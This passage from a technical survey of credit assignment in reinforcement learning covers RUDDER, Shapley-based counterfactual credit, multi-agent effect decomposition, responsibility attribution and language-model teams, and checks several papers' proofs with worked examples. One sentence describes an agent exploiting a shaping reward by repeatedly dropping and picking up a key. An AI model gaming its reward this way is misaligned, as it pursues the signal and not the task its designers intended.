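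Researchers now apply the hindsight ratio to language models, where the actions may be single tokens (word fragments) or whole turns. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) treats the ratio as the ideal measure of a token's credit but uses it only for analysis. Estimating it precisely would require many alternative continuations of the same text or an additional model. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids training such a model by putting the actual outcome in the agent's prompt and using the agent's responses as a stand-in for the hindsight distribution. The quality of the credit depends on how well the language model evaluates its own past actions.

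### Whether this is a counterfactual

In the terms used here, the coefficient is interventional, although Meulemans and colleagues present it as an answer to whether the agent would still have got the reward after another action. It compares how often the reward follows each action, averaged over all the noise, without inferring the noise in the episode where the reward came. They make this distinction in their appendix and note that conditional and interventional probabilities agree here, as they do for any agent that learns from its own actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* likewise remarks that "counterfactual" in this literature has meant conditioning on hindsight, not the concept from causal theory.

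In the patient example with the coin-tossing policy, the coefficient of treatment for recovery is $0.8/0.65-1\approx+0.23$ under any coupling. But the share of treated, recovered patients who would have recovered anyway depends on the coupling, and can be anything from 0.375 to 0.625. For the door, the corresponding share lies between 0 and 1/9, because the key has such a large effect that the coupling hardly matters.

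A coefficient of zero can be even more misleading. It means that the action does not change the chance of the reward, but a particular reward may still have depended on the action. For example, when an agent bets on a fair coin, both bets have a coefficient of zero, yet whenever the agent wins, the other bet would have lost.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* describes the factor in its return-based version as the effect of an action when later decisions and the environment's randomness are held fixed. This is true only under a particular coupling. For a treated patient who recovered, the factor is $1-0.65/0.8\approx0.19$. If we held the patient's noise fixed and tossed the coin again, the probability that the patient no longer recovered would be 0.19 under the shared ordering, 0.25 with independent noise and 0.31 under the reversed ordering.

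We therefore lose the ability to say whether the reward in a particular episode would have come anyway. This matters when someone wants to know whether a treatment saved a given patient. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. We also lose some precision. If we could compute what the door would have done both with and without the key in each episode, the variance of the gradient would fall from 0.04 to between 0.01 and 0.0225, depending on the coupling.

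In return, the coefficients can be identified from the agent's own experience, without a coupling, inferred noise or a simulator that can replay an episode. Averages are also the right target for improving a policy. For example, if the reward is either 0 or 1, the ratio for success is $Q^\pi(s,a)/V^\pi(s)$, so the ratio ranks the actions in a state by their expected reward, as *TreeHCA* (2026) points out.

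Adding the hindsight statistic of Mesnard and colleagues to the classifier's inputs could make the coefficients more specific to an episode, because the comparison would then cover only episodes with similar luck. Meulemans and colleagues suggest this extension but leave it to future work.

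## Redistributing reward over the steps of an episode

Contribution coefficients change how the agent learns from each reward without moving it. Another approach is to move the reward to a different step. Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 3 and opens a door at step 90 for a reward of 1. If the agent got some of that reward at step 3, an ordinary algorithm would learn the value of picking up the key much sooner.

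However, an agent can learn the wrong behavior from extra rewards. If it earns 0.1 whenever it picks up the key, it may learn to drop the key and pick it up again. Reward redistribution prevents this by requiring the new per-step rewards to add up to the original return in every episode. Every policy then has the same expected return as before, so the best policy doesn't change. It also doesn't change if the sum differs from the return by an amount whose average doesn't depend on the policy.

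### Paying for changes in the expected return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, ask which redistribution makes learning easiest. Their answer is one where the expected future reward is always zero, so that an agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. If the original process pays only at the end, this requires the expected reward for step $t$ to be

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

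The first step gets its full Q-value. All the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, which leaves the expected final reward.

Without discounting, this difference is the advantage of the new action plus the luck of the preceding transition. The reward at a single step therefore mixes skill and luck, but the luck averages out over many episodes.

The Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return at every step and rewards the agent with the change in that prediction. A correction at the end makes up for any prediction error. A poor predictor can slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. In the Atari game Bowling, where the score arrives only at the end of an episode, the network moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball. Across 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than PPO in 32 and finished with a higher score in 29.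 The gains were clearest in games with long-delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, and that it can introduce spurious rewards.

### Learning hidden rewards from a causal graph

RUDDER's network does not explain why a step earned its reward. In 2023, Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed generative return decomposition to fill this gap. They assume that the environment has a reward $r_t$ at every step but reveals only the total, $R$. They also split the state and the action into components, such as a robot's joint angles and motor forces, and learn which components affect which:

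$$\begin{aligned}
s_{i,t+1}&=f_i(C^{s\to s}_i\odot s_t,\;C^{a\to s}_i\odot a_t,\;\varepsilon^s_{i,t})\\
r_t&=g(C^{s\to r}\odot s_t,\;C^{a\to r}\odot a_t,\;\varepsilon^r_t)\\
R&=\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}r_t
\end{aligned}$$

Each $C$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ is componentwise multiplication. A one means the causal graph has an arrow from the corresponding input, and a zero removes that input.

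The method fits the reward function so that the predicted rewards add up to the recorded return. It fits the transition functions to the recorded states and penalizes arrows to keep the graph sparse. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards, using only the state components that affect them directly or through later states.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the graph, the transition functions and the hidden rewards are identifiable if the agent observes the full state, there are no hidden confounders, and no variable affects another within the same time step. The proof also requires the graph and the functions to stay the same over time and the noise to be independent and additive. It assumes faithfulness, as does the theorem behind counterfactual credit assignment.

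The proof finds the reward function by regressing the return on features of the states and actions, summed over the episode. This gives a unique answer only if those sums vary separately. Suppose that pulling the right lever always leads to a green room, and that every episode with a green room has a return of 1. Assigning the reward to the lever or to the room would then fit every episode equally well, and a penalised regression would split the reward between them. Faithfulness excludes exact links of this kind, but an almost exact link would still make the two hard to separate with limited data.

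Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of each episode. Over five runs per task, it learned faster and scored higher than three versions of earlier redistribution methods. Its best average score was about 15,000 against 12,500 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 6,500 against 6,000 on the four-legged Ant. Ant's state has 111 components, of which the simulator uses only 27. Noise in the unused components lowered the other methods' scores but did not affect the new method's.

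The penalty on arrows needs tuning. In the Swimmer task, with no penalty on the arrows from state to reward, the model kept 78 per cent of them and scored 159 after a million steps. With a moderate penalty it kept 66 per cent and scored 262, and with a strong one it kept 17 per cent and scored 158. Scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 94.

This method recovers the rewards that the environment computes. That helps when a robot earns a reward for every stride. It helps much less in the key-and-door example, because the true reward comes at step 90 and an accurate model would assign it to that step.

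### Two actions that must both be right

Redistributing reward requires dividing credit among actions that succeed only together. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, each with a 0.5 chance of being right, and gets a reward of 1 only if both are right. The expected return is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after a right first choice and 1 after a right second one. The advantage of each right choice is the increase in expected return, which is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second choice therefore gets twice as much credit, although a mistake in either would have lost the reward.

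In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim redistribute reward over the steps of an episode with a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Players join a team in random order, and each player's share is the average change in the team's result when that player joins. This is the only rule that divides the whole result among the players, gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to players who never change the result, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

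Here the players are the $T$ actions of one recorded episode, and joining means being replaced. Let $G$ be the recorded return and $G^Z$ the average return when a reference policy chooses the actions in the set $Z$ again. The loss from replacing them is $f(Z)=G-G^Z$, and the credit of action $t$ is

$$\phi_t=\sum_{Z\not\ni t}\frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\Big[f(Z\cup\{t\})-f(Z)\Big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the actions in $Z$ come before $t$ in a random order.

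In the example, suppose both choices were right and the reference policy also chooses by coin toss. Replacing either action alone leaves a 0.5 chance of success, so $f=0.5$. Replacing both leaves a 0.25 chance, so $f=0.75$. Replacing the first action lowers the chance of success by 0.5 in the half of the orders where it is replaced first, and by 0.25 in the half where it is replaced second. Its credit is therefore $\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.25)=0.375$, and by symmetry the second action gets the same.

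| | First action | Second action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RUDDER's ideal redistribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Shapley credit | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The last two rows add up to 0.75 because they measure the success against the 0.25 that coin-tossing would have earned anyway.

### Replaying an episode with some actions redrawn

To find $G^Z$, the method replays the episode in a simulator from the same starting state. At each step it follows these rules:

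1. If the step is in $Z$, draw the action from the reference policy.
2. If it is not, keep the recorded action as long as the replay is in the recorded state. Otherwise draw an action from the agent's own policy.
3. If both the state and the action match the record, keep the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise draw new ones.

The third rule is a choice of coupling that gives each state-action pair its own independent noise, as with the doors that have separate coin tosses. Li and colleagues correctly say that this assumption does not constrain the MDP, but it does affect the credit in individual episodes.

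They want credit to meet four criteria:

- Causal admissibility: an action that does not affect the outcome gets no credit.
- Causal power: an action that does affect it gets some.
- Causal normality: with equal effects, an action gets more credit if the alternatives that would have changed the outcome are more probable under the reference policy.
- Causal effect scaling: with the same reference policy, a larger effect brings more credit.

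The proof of the second criterion has a gap. It shows that at least one term in the Shapley sum is not zero, but positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose an agent has three options worth 0, 1 and 2, takes the middle one, and the reference policy picks among them at random. The reference policy's choice is worth 1 on average, so the action gets zero credit, even though either of the other options would have changed the reward.

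### Whether the best policy stays the best

The credits in an episode add up to $G-G^{\text{ref}}$, where $G^{\text{ref}}$ is the return when the reference policy makes every choice. If the reference policy is fixed, the average of $G^{\text{ref}}$ is the same whatever the agent does, so maximising the average total credit is the same as maximising the average return.

During training, however, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the reference. The two averages are then equal, so the expected total credit is zero for every policy and there is nothing to maximise. Treating the reference as a frozen copy of the current policy repairs the argument for a single update.

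A second problem concerns the individual steps. The paper states that one can multiply each action's score, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, by that action's own credit and get the ordinary policy gradient on average. But the proof multiplies the sum of all the scores by the total credit, which is a different calculation. The four possible episodes in the example show the difference:

| Choices | Return | Credit, first action | Credit, second action |
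|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| right, wrong | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| wrong, right | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| wrong, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

One parameter sets the log-odds of a right second choice after a right first one. The true gradient for this parameter is 0.125, but the second action's own credit gives only 0.094. The rest of the second action's effect is in the first action's credit, which is 0.375 if the second choice was right and 0.125 if it was wrong. The learning algorithm adds up the credits from each step onwards, so it misses the part assigned to the earlier step.

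The damage is limited when the reference is a copy of the current policy. Ignoring discounting, an action's average credit is then its advantage multiplied by the chance that a replay still reaches the same state after redrawing the actions that precede it in the random order. For the second action, the replay keeps the first action half the time. Otherwise it redraws the first action and has a 0.5 chance of reaching the same state, so the factor is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.75$. The factor is always positive, so good actions still get positive credit on average, and an agent with separate parameters for every state will still move towards better actions. In a neural network that shares parameters between states, though, the factor changes the relative weight of different steps, so the update can point in a somewhat different direction from the true gradient.

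### Estimating the credits

An exact calculation would need a replay for each of the $2^T$ sets of actions. To avoid this, Li and colleagues rewrite the Shapley formula so that every replay contributes to every action's credit:

$$\phi_t=\sum_Z\kappa_t(Z)\,f(Z),\qquad
\kappa_t(Z)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|-1}} & \text{if } t\in Z\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|}} & \text{if } t\notin Z\end{cases}$$

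The estimator draws $M$ sets at random, replays the episode once for each, and divides each weight by the probability of drawing that set. Very small and very large sets have the largest weights, so the estimator draws them with higher probability. An episode of $T$ steps then requires about $MT$ simulated steps in addition to the $T$ real ones. Estimating each action's credit separately would require about $MT^2$. A learned value function can replace the end of a replay, which reduces the variance but adds bias if the value function is wrong.

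With only one replay per episode, the estimates are very noisy. For the two right choices above, the estimator draws each of the three possible sets with probability 1/3. If it redraws only the first action and the new choice is wrong, the first action gets a credit of 1.5 and the second gets −1.5. If the new choice is right, both get 0. Each action's average credit is the correct 0.375, but no single replay gives that value.

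This also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for low variance, which is that when few actions matter, most credits are zero and add no noise to the gradient. That can be true of exact credits, but a one-replay estimate gives an irrelevant action some credit, positive or negative, whenever the replay's return differs from the recorded one.

The learning algorithm, $\phi$-PPO, runs PPO with these estimates in place of the environment's rewards. It also uses prioritised trajectory replay, which stores past episodes and replays the parts with large credits more often.

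### The SkillLuck experiment

In SkillLuck, the first of 100 actions leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides a reward of similar size early on. No other action affects the reward. Every reward has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times, for up to 3,000 episodes per run, and gave $\phi$-PPO one replay per episode.

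Without noise, several older methods did as well as $\phi$-PPO or better. With noise of $\sigma=3$, $\phi$-PPO beat all of them, and both REINFORCE and ordinary PPO failed. $\phi$-PPO used twice as many simulated steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In a related test with $\sigma=10$, where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, it succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58 per cent for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO.

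The paper presents SkillLuck as a case where only its method gives the first action more credit for skill than for luck, but this is true only on average. In a simplified version without noise or discounting, a coin-tossing policy is both agent and reference, and the luck branch's coin toss stays fixed when later actions change. The first action then gets 0.125 after a success on the skill branch, 0.25 after a win on the luck branch, and −0.25 after a loss there. The luck branch averages zero, as it should, but in a lucky episode choosing it gets twice as much credit as choosing skill and succeeding. The calculation is still correct, because with that coin toss the luck branch was the better choice.

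### When shared noise cancels

Li and colleagues say the results are good under noise because the recorded episode and its replay share the same noise, which cancels in the difference between them. But the third replay rule draws new noise as soon as the state or action differs from the record.

The paper's illustration shows the conflict. An agent chooses 0 or 1, and its return is that number plus 100 times the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1). The paper gives the effect of choosing 1 as exactly 1, with no variance. This is right if the same coin toss applies to both choices, but under the replay rule, changing the choice also means tossing the coin again. Compared with a reference policy that always chooses 0, the credit for choosing 1 is then 51 if the original toss was 1 and −49 if it was 0. The credit still averages 1, but almost all of the noise remains.

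In SkillLuck, how much shared noise helps depends on which action is changed. Changing only the last action redraws only the last step's noise. The noise from earlier steps cancels, and with $\sigma=3$ the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of about 4. Changing the first action moves the replay to the other branch and redraws the noise at all 100 steps. If every step's reward is noisy, the standard deviation is then about 40, compared with 29 for a single return. Once the agent has learned the right last action, the skill branch is better by about 0.45. Averaging 3,000 such differences would leave a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than that advantage. If the experiments followed the published rule, then, shared noise cannot explain how the agent learned the first choice within the limit. Perhaps the simulator shared more noise than the rule describes,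 or reusing stored episodes helped.

The redrawing also gives credit to irrelevant actions. Changing one of the middle actions leaves the path the same but redraws that step's reward noise. The original action therefore gets part of the credit or blame for the noise, even with unlimited replays. With $\sigma=3$, this amount is typically around 1, as large as the reward the agent is trying to earn. The criterion of causal admissibility technically still holds, because every action affects the outcome in a model with separate noise for each action. Using the same noise for all actions at a step would remove the problem and fit the same MDP equally well.

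### The Combinatorial Lock

The Combinatorial Lock tests long delays without noise. The agent has to make the correct choice $T$ times in a row to earn a reward of 1. At any point it can take a shortcut, which ends the episode with a reward worth slightly less than half as much after discounting. Each method started with one successful episode in memory and had 20 runs of up to 10,000 episodes. $\phi$-PPO used 16 replays per episode.

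$\phi$-PPO with prioritised replay was the only method that still worked on chains longer than 10, and every older method had failed by length 15. $\phi$-PPO also failed without prioritised replay, and adding prioritised replay to ordinary PPO did not make it work. Performance also fell on the longest chains, because a replay that changes several actions almost never completes the lock.

The Shapley formula may explain why both parts are necessary. Without the shortcuts, and with 25 binary choices made by coin toss, each action in a successful episode gets a credit of about 0.04, whereas the first action's advantage is only about 0.00000003. But averaged over fresh episodes, the first action's credit is as small as its advantage, so the larger credit helps only if the agent keeps returning to the rare success.

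Li and colleagues acknowledge that, on the lock, $\phi$-PPO needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not less total simulation. With 16 replays, each episode takes 17 times as many simulated steps. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. They ran all their learning experiments in small artificial environments and left Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

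### The causal basis of earlier methods

According to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, earlier credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, COCOA and counterfactual credit assignment, are not based on the counterfactuals of structural causal models. This claim is fair for RUDDER, which predicts returns without modelling the noise, and for COCOA, whose coefficients are interventional.

It is wrong about counterfactual credit assignment. Mesnard and colleagues define the counterfactual episode in an SCM by the usual three steps, and they use that definition in their theorem about the learned values.

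The Shapley method adds a way to divide credit among several actions at once. Counterfactual credit assignment treats the agent's later actions as chance, so it has no rule for dividing a reward between two actions that were both needed to earn it.

### Credit depends on the reference policy

The shares also depend on what the reference policy would have done. In the two-choice example, suppose the reference policy gets the first choice right 90 per cent of the time and still tosses a coin for the second. For the same recorded episode, in which both choices are right, the first action's credit falls from 0.375 to 0.075, and the second's rises to 0.475.

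Li and colleagues show the same effect in DoorKey, where an agent on a 5-by-5 grid must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They took one optimal episode of 13 steps and estimated its credits with 4,096 replays for each of two reference policies. The first policy chose at random among the seven actions. The second always moved along the shortest path to the goal, ignoring walls, and never picked up the key or opened the door.

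When credit was measured against random actions, nearly every step got the same amount, because one wrong move anywhere could spoil the plan. Credit shrank only after the door was open, when even a random agent had some chance of reaching the goal. When credit was measured against the navigating policy, the steps after the door got almost none, since that policy would have taken them anyway. Equal credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and each move in the first room that the navigating policy would not have made. Under both reference policies, picking up the key earned about as much credit as opening the door five steps later, although the environment gave no reward for picking up the key.

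The two sets of credits are equally correct. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug may deserve much of the credit for a recovery if the comparison is with no treatment, but none if it is with a colleague who would have prescribed the same drug.

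## Dividing an effect among several agents and the environment

When a doctor works with others, a different prescription may also change what the others do next. Part of the prescription's effect on the patient then comes from their responses, and we may want to know how large that part is.

### One action among several agents

In a multi-agent MDP, $n$ agents act in the same environment. The SCM gives each agent its own function and noise, and the next state depends on all their actions:

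$$a_{i,t}=f_i(s_t,U^i_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f_s(s_t,a_{1,t},\dots,a_{n,t},U^s_t)$$

All the noise variables are independent, so one agent can influence another only through the state. Let $Y$ be the outcome, for example 1 if treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. The total counterfactual effect of giving one agent a different action $a$ in a recorded trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)$$

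*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* applies this to a version of the sepsis simulator in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82, so the total counterfactual effect is 0.82. This total includes the drug's effect on the patient and the effects of every later decision that the AI and the clinician would have made differently.

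### Splitting the effect in two

The method separates these using natural interventions. A natural intervention sets an action to the value it would have had if some earlier action had been different and the noise had stayed the same, rather than to a fixed value.

This makes it possible to construct a mixed case. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but from then on the AI and the clinician act as they would have acted after vasopressors. In the sepsis example, this alone raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.374, which is the total agent-specific effect. Changing the treatment at step 10 as well raises it by another 0.446, to 0.82. In symbols, with $Y_{\text{mix}}$ for the outcome in the mixed case,

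$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)=\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mix}}\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mix}}\mid\tau]-\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]\big)$$

The second bracket is the reverse state-specific effect, here −0.446. It is called "reverse" because it measures the loss from switching back from the new treatment to the old one while keeping the later actions unchanged. So 45.6 per cent of the total effect runs through the agents' later actions and 54.4 per cent through the patient's state.

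No experiment can produce the mixed case, because the doctors in it respond as if the patient had received a different treatment. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al.) proves that even the average of the agents' part cannot be identified from experiments if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Both papers therefore assume noise monotonicity.

### Why the two forward effects do not add up

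A grid-world experiment shows why measuring both parts from the recorded episode fails. In this method, which might seem simpler, one changes only the later actions, then separately changes only the action's direct influence on the state, and adds the two effects.

Two actors fetch coloured objects and deliver them to locations of the same colour. A planner, a pre-trained Llama 2 language model, tells the actors which box to examine, which object to pick up and where to take it. Some cells carry a random penalty, which is much smaller for an actor whose object matches the cell's colour. In the recorded episode, both actors delivered pink objects, for a total reward of 183. The intervention makes the second actor disobey the planner and pick up a green object. The planner then sends that actor through green cells to the green location.

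We can calculate the average return for each combination of object and route from the reward table in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition*. The figures below are undiscounted. As in the experiment, the mixed cases change only the penalties, not the delivery rewards.

| Second actor's object | Recorded route (pink cells) | New route (green cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | 183 | 94 |
| Green | 3 | 214 |

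Changing only the route lowers the return by 89, and changing only the object lowers it by 180, because in both cases the object no longer matches the cells. These two effects add up to −269, but changing both raises the return by 31, because the object and the cells match again.

The decomposition avoids this problem by making the changes one after the other. Changing the route first lowers the reward by 89, and then changing the object raises it by 120, for a total gain of 31. The decomposition is equally exact in the opposite order, where changing the object first lowers the reward by 180 and then changing the route raises it by 211. The agents' part is therefore −89 or +211, depending on the order, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either order. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley rule would, gives +61 for the agents and −30 for the state. The split of 45.6 and 54.4 per cent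 in the sepsis case may likewise depend on the order.

### Dividing the agents' part

The method uses the Shapley rule to divide the agents' part of the effect among the agents. It measures each group's contribution by its agent-specific effect, which is the change in the outcome if the group's members act as they would have after the alternative action and all other agents repeat their recorded actions.

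In the sepsis case, the AI's later recommendations account for about 26.5 per cent of the total effect and the clinician's later decisions for about 19.1 per cent. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* suggests using these shares to assign blame. A clinician who could not have predicted how the AI would respond would then bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the choice at step 10.

A larger test used 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions, each with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the AI's and the clinician's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 per cent. The clinician's share fell as the clinician's trust in the AI increased, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

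Path-specific effects, an older approach, measure the part of an effect that travels along chosen arrows of the causal graph. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how this approach can miss an agent's influence. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. To isolate the clinician's part, the older method removes the arrow from the AI's changed treatment to the patient's state. The patient's condition then never changes, so neither do the clinician's decisions, and the effect is always zero. The agent-specific effect lets the clinician respond to the condition the patient would have been in after the changed treatment.

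In the grid world, the Shapley rule assigns all of the agents' part of the effect to the second actor and nothing to the planner, even though the planner's new instruction sent that actor down the green route. The planner acts on the environment only through the actors, so changing its instruction has no effect if the actor's moves are held fixed, and the instruction is no longer needed if those moves are changed directly. The planner's zero is correct under the definition but would mislead an investigation into who gave a harmful order.

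A second experiment intervened on the planner instead, making it tell the actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now ran through the agents, specifically through the second actor's response.

These shares also depend on the coupling. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, assuming a wrong order of the actions often led to large errors in the agent-specific effects. Assuming the exact reverse order caused little error, as expected, because reversing the order leaves the pairs of outcomes unchanged. In the sepsis simulator, five other randomly chosen orders gave similar average shares. This suggests that the averages don't depend much on the order, but a single patient's shares could still be wrong.

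### Dividing the state's part

To divide the state's part among time steps, the method asks how much each step's noise would help to predict it. Let $\Delta=Y_{\text{mix}}-Y_a$, whose average is the reverse state-specific effect. The share of step $k$ is

$$\psi_k=\frac{\text{variance of }\Delta\text{ removed by learning the noise at step }k}{\text{total variance of }\Delta}\times\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\tau]$$

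where the noise of all earlier steps is already known. This is called the step's intrinsic contribution. If $\Delta$ has any variance, the shares add up to the whole effect.

In the sepsis case, the method attributed nearly all of the state's part of the effect to step 13, three steps after the changed treatment. Knowing the patient's counterfactual state at that step would remove almost all the uncertainty. For 437 other alternative actions, the method also usually singled out a few steps. In the grid world, it singled out the four steps where the second actor crossed green cells.

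The method gives no share of an effect to a step whose contribution is certain, even if that contribution is large. Suppose an actor crosses two cells, and carrying the wrong object adds a penalty of exactly 30 in the first and either 25 or 35 in the second. The average penalty is 30 in each cell, but the method assigns all 60 to the second because only that penalty varies. If nothing is uncertain, the method does not divide the effect. The shares are better read as a guide to which states one needs to know than as a measure of how much harm each step did.

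### Actual causes and responsibility

Measuring an effect starts with one proposed change, but courts and accident investigators more often start with an outcome and look for the actions that caused it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this second problem for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. In its model, each agent has an information state, which contains whatever the agent bases its next action on.

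Under the traditional legal "but-for" test, a set of actions is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without them and this is not true of any smaller set. The test can give odd results when agents react to what has happened. Suppose an assassin can poison a victim's water at either of two times and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it the first time, and the victim dies. Preventing only the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water the second time. The but-for cause therefore consists of poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time.

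Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition that allows holding other actions at their actual values. Holding the second action at "not poison" makes the first poisoning the sole cause. But the definition has trouble when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it, the victim would have lived. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of death, even though the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

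Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the actions in a but-for set into two groups. An action belongs to the actual cause if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative scenario. If the information would have been different, the action is a contingency, which has to be set for the outcome to change but isn't to blame. In the first story, the cause is the first poisoning, and the second action is a contingency. In the second story, the cause is the assassin's choice of the wine.

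A degree of responsibility measures how much an agent took part in such causes. The standard rule, due to Hana Chockler and Halpern, finds the cause in which the agent's share is largest and divides the number of the agent's actions in that cause by the total number in the cause and its contingency. The assassin with a backup plan gets a degree of 1/2, but would get 1 without the plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingency actions out of the total, so that planning further harm no longer lowers the agent's degree of responsibility. They also average over several causes instead of using one.

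The definitions were tested on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in games that the two agents failed to win. In half of the games with twelve agent actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly placed at least two actions in a cause, and the but-for definition at least three, judged by the paper's information-state criterion. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting these errors was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the rule.

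The Shapley shares of an effect always add up to the effect, but degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1. Two guards who fail to prevent a theft each have a degree of 1 if either could have prevented it alone, and 1/2 if both would have had to act. The definitions of actual cause assume that all the noise is known, so every counterfactual has a definite answer, whereas a total counterfactual effect averages over the noise values that fit the record.

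### The counterfactual baseline for teams

Agents trained as a team have a similar problem, because an agent cannot determine from a shared reward whether it helped. One early solution, difference rewards, gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action. This usually requires extra simulations and a sensible choice of default.

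Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace both with a learned Q-function that takes the state and everybody's actions as input. Each agent $i$ has its own advantage:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a})=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a'_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ the other agents' actions, and $h_i$ what agent $i$ has observed. The sum is a valid baseline because it does not depend on the action agent $i$ took.

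Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 only if both press a button, and each presses it half the time. If both press, each has an advantage of $1-0.5=0.5$. If only the first presses, its advantage is 0, because its action could not have changed the result. The second agent's advantage is then −0.5. When both press, the advantages add up to 1, although the team did only 0.75 better than its average. The Shapley rule would instead give each agent 0.375, as in the earlier example of two choices in a row.

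The counterfactual here redraws one agent's action at one step and keeps its teammates' simultaneous actions as recorded. It does not replay anything after that step. The Q-function averages over all later noise and includes the teammates' later reactions, so the result is interventional and combines the action's direct effect with the effect of those reactions. In small StarCraft battles, where each unit was a separate agent with a limited view, the method did better on average than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods tested. Its best agents were competitive with controllers that had access to the full game state.

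### Learning each agent's reward

Other methods divide the return without considering an alternative action. *STAS* (2023) trains a network to approximate a Shapley value for each agent at each time step, with the values constrained to add up to the return. In *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) object that team rewards are often not sums of separate contributions. For example, a medic may be essential to the attackers' success without scoring anything.

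Their method, CAST, extends their earlier work on hidden rewards to teams. Each agent has a hidden individual reward that depends on the agent's own action and a learned selection of state components. An unknown function mixes the individual rewards into the team's reward, and the team's rewards add up to the return. They show that if the mixing function is invertible and faithfulness holds, the causal graph is identifiable and the individual rewards are identifiable up to a monotonic transformation. They report state-of-the-art results on small cooperative games.

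CAST estimates which reward function fits the record, and the agents then learn from its output. It does not compute a counterfactual. An increasing transformation of the rewards can change the best policy, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot. Their claim holds for a single choice between rewards that are certain, but not in general. Rewards of 1 and 10 have a larger sum than rewards of 5 and 5, but their logarithms have a smaller sum, so an agent that learned from the logarithms would choose the worse option.

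### Teams of language models

With language models, one can remove a teammate and run the team again. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning about a mathematical problem and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}$$

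where $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the score when the Solver answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so it has no counterfactual of its own. It learns from a mixture of the joint and solo scores, which gives more weight to the joint score if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

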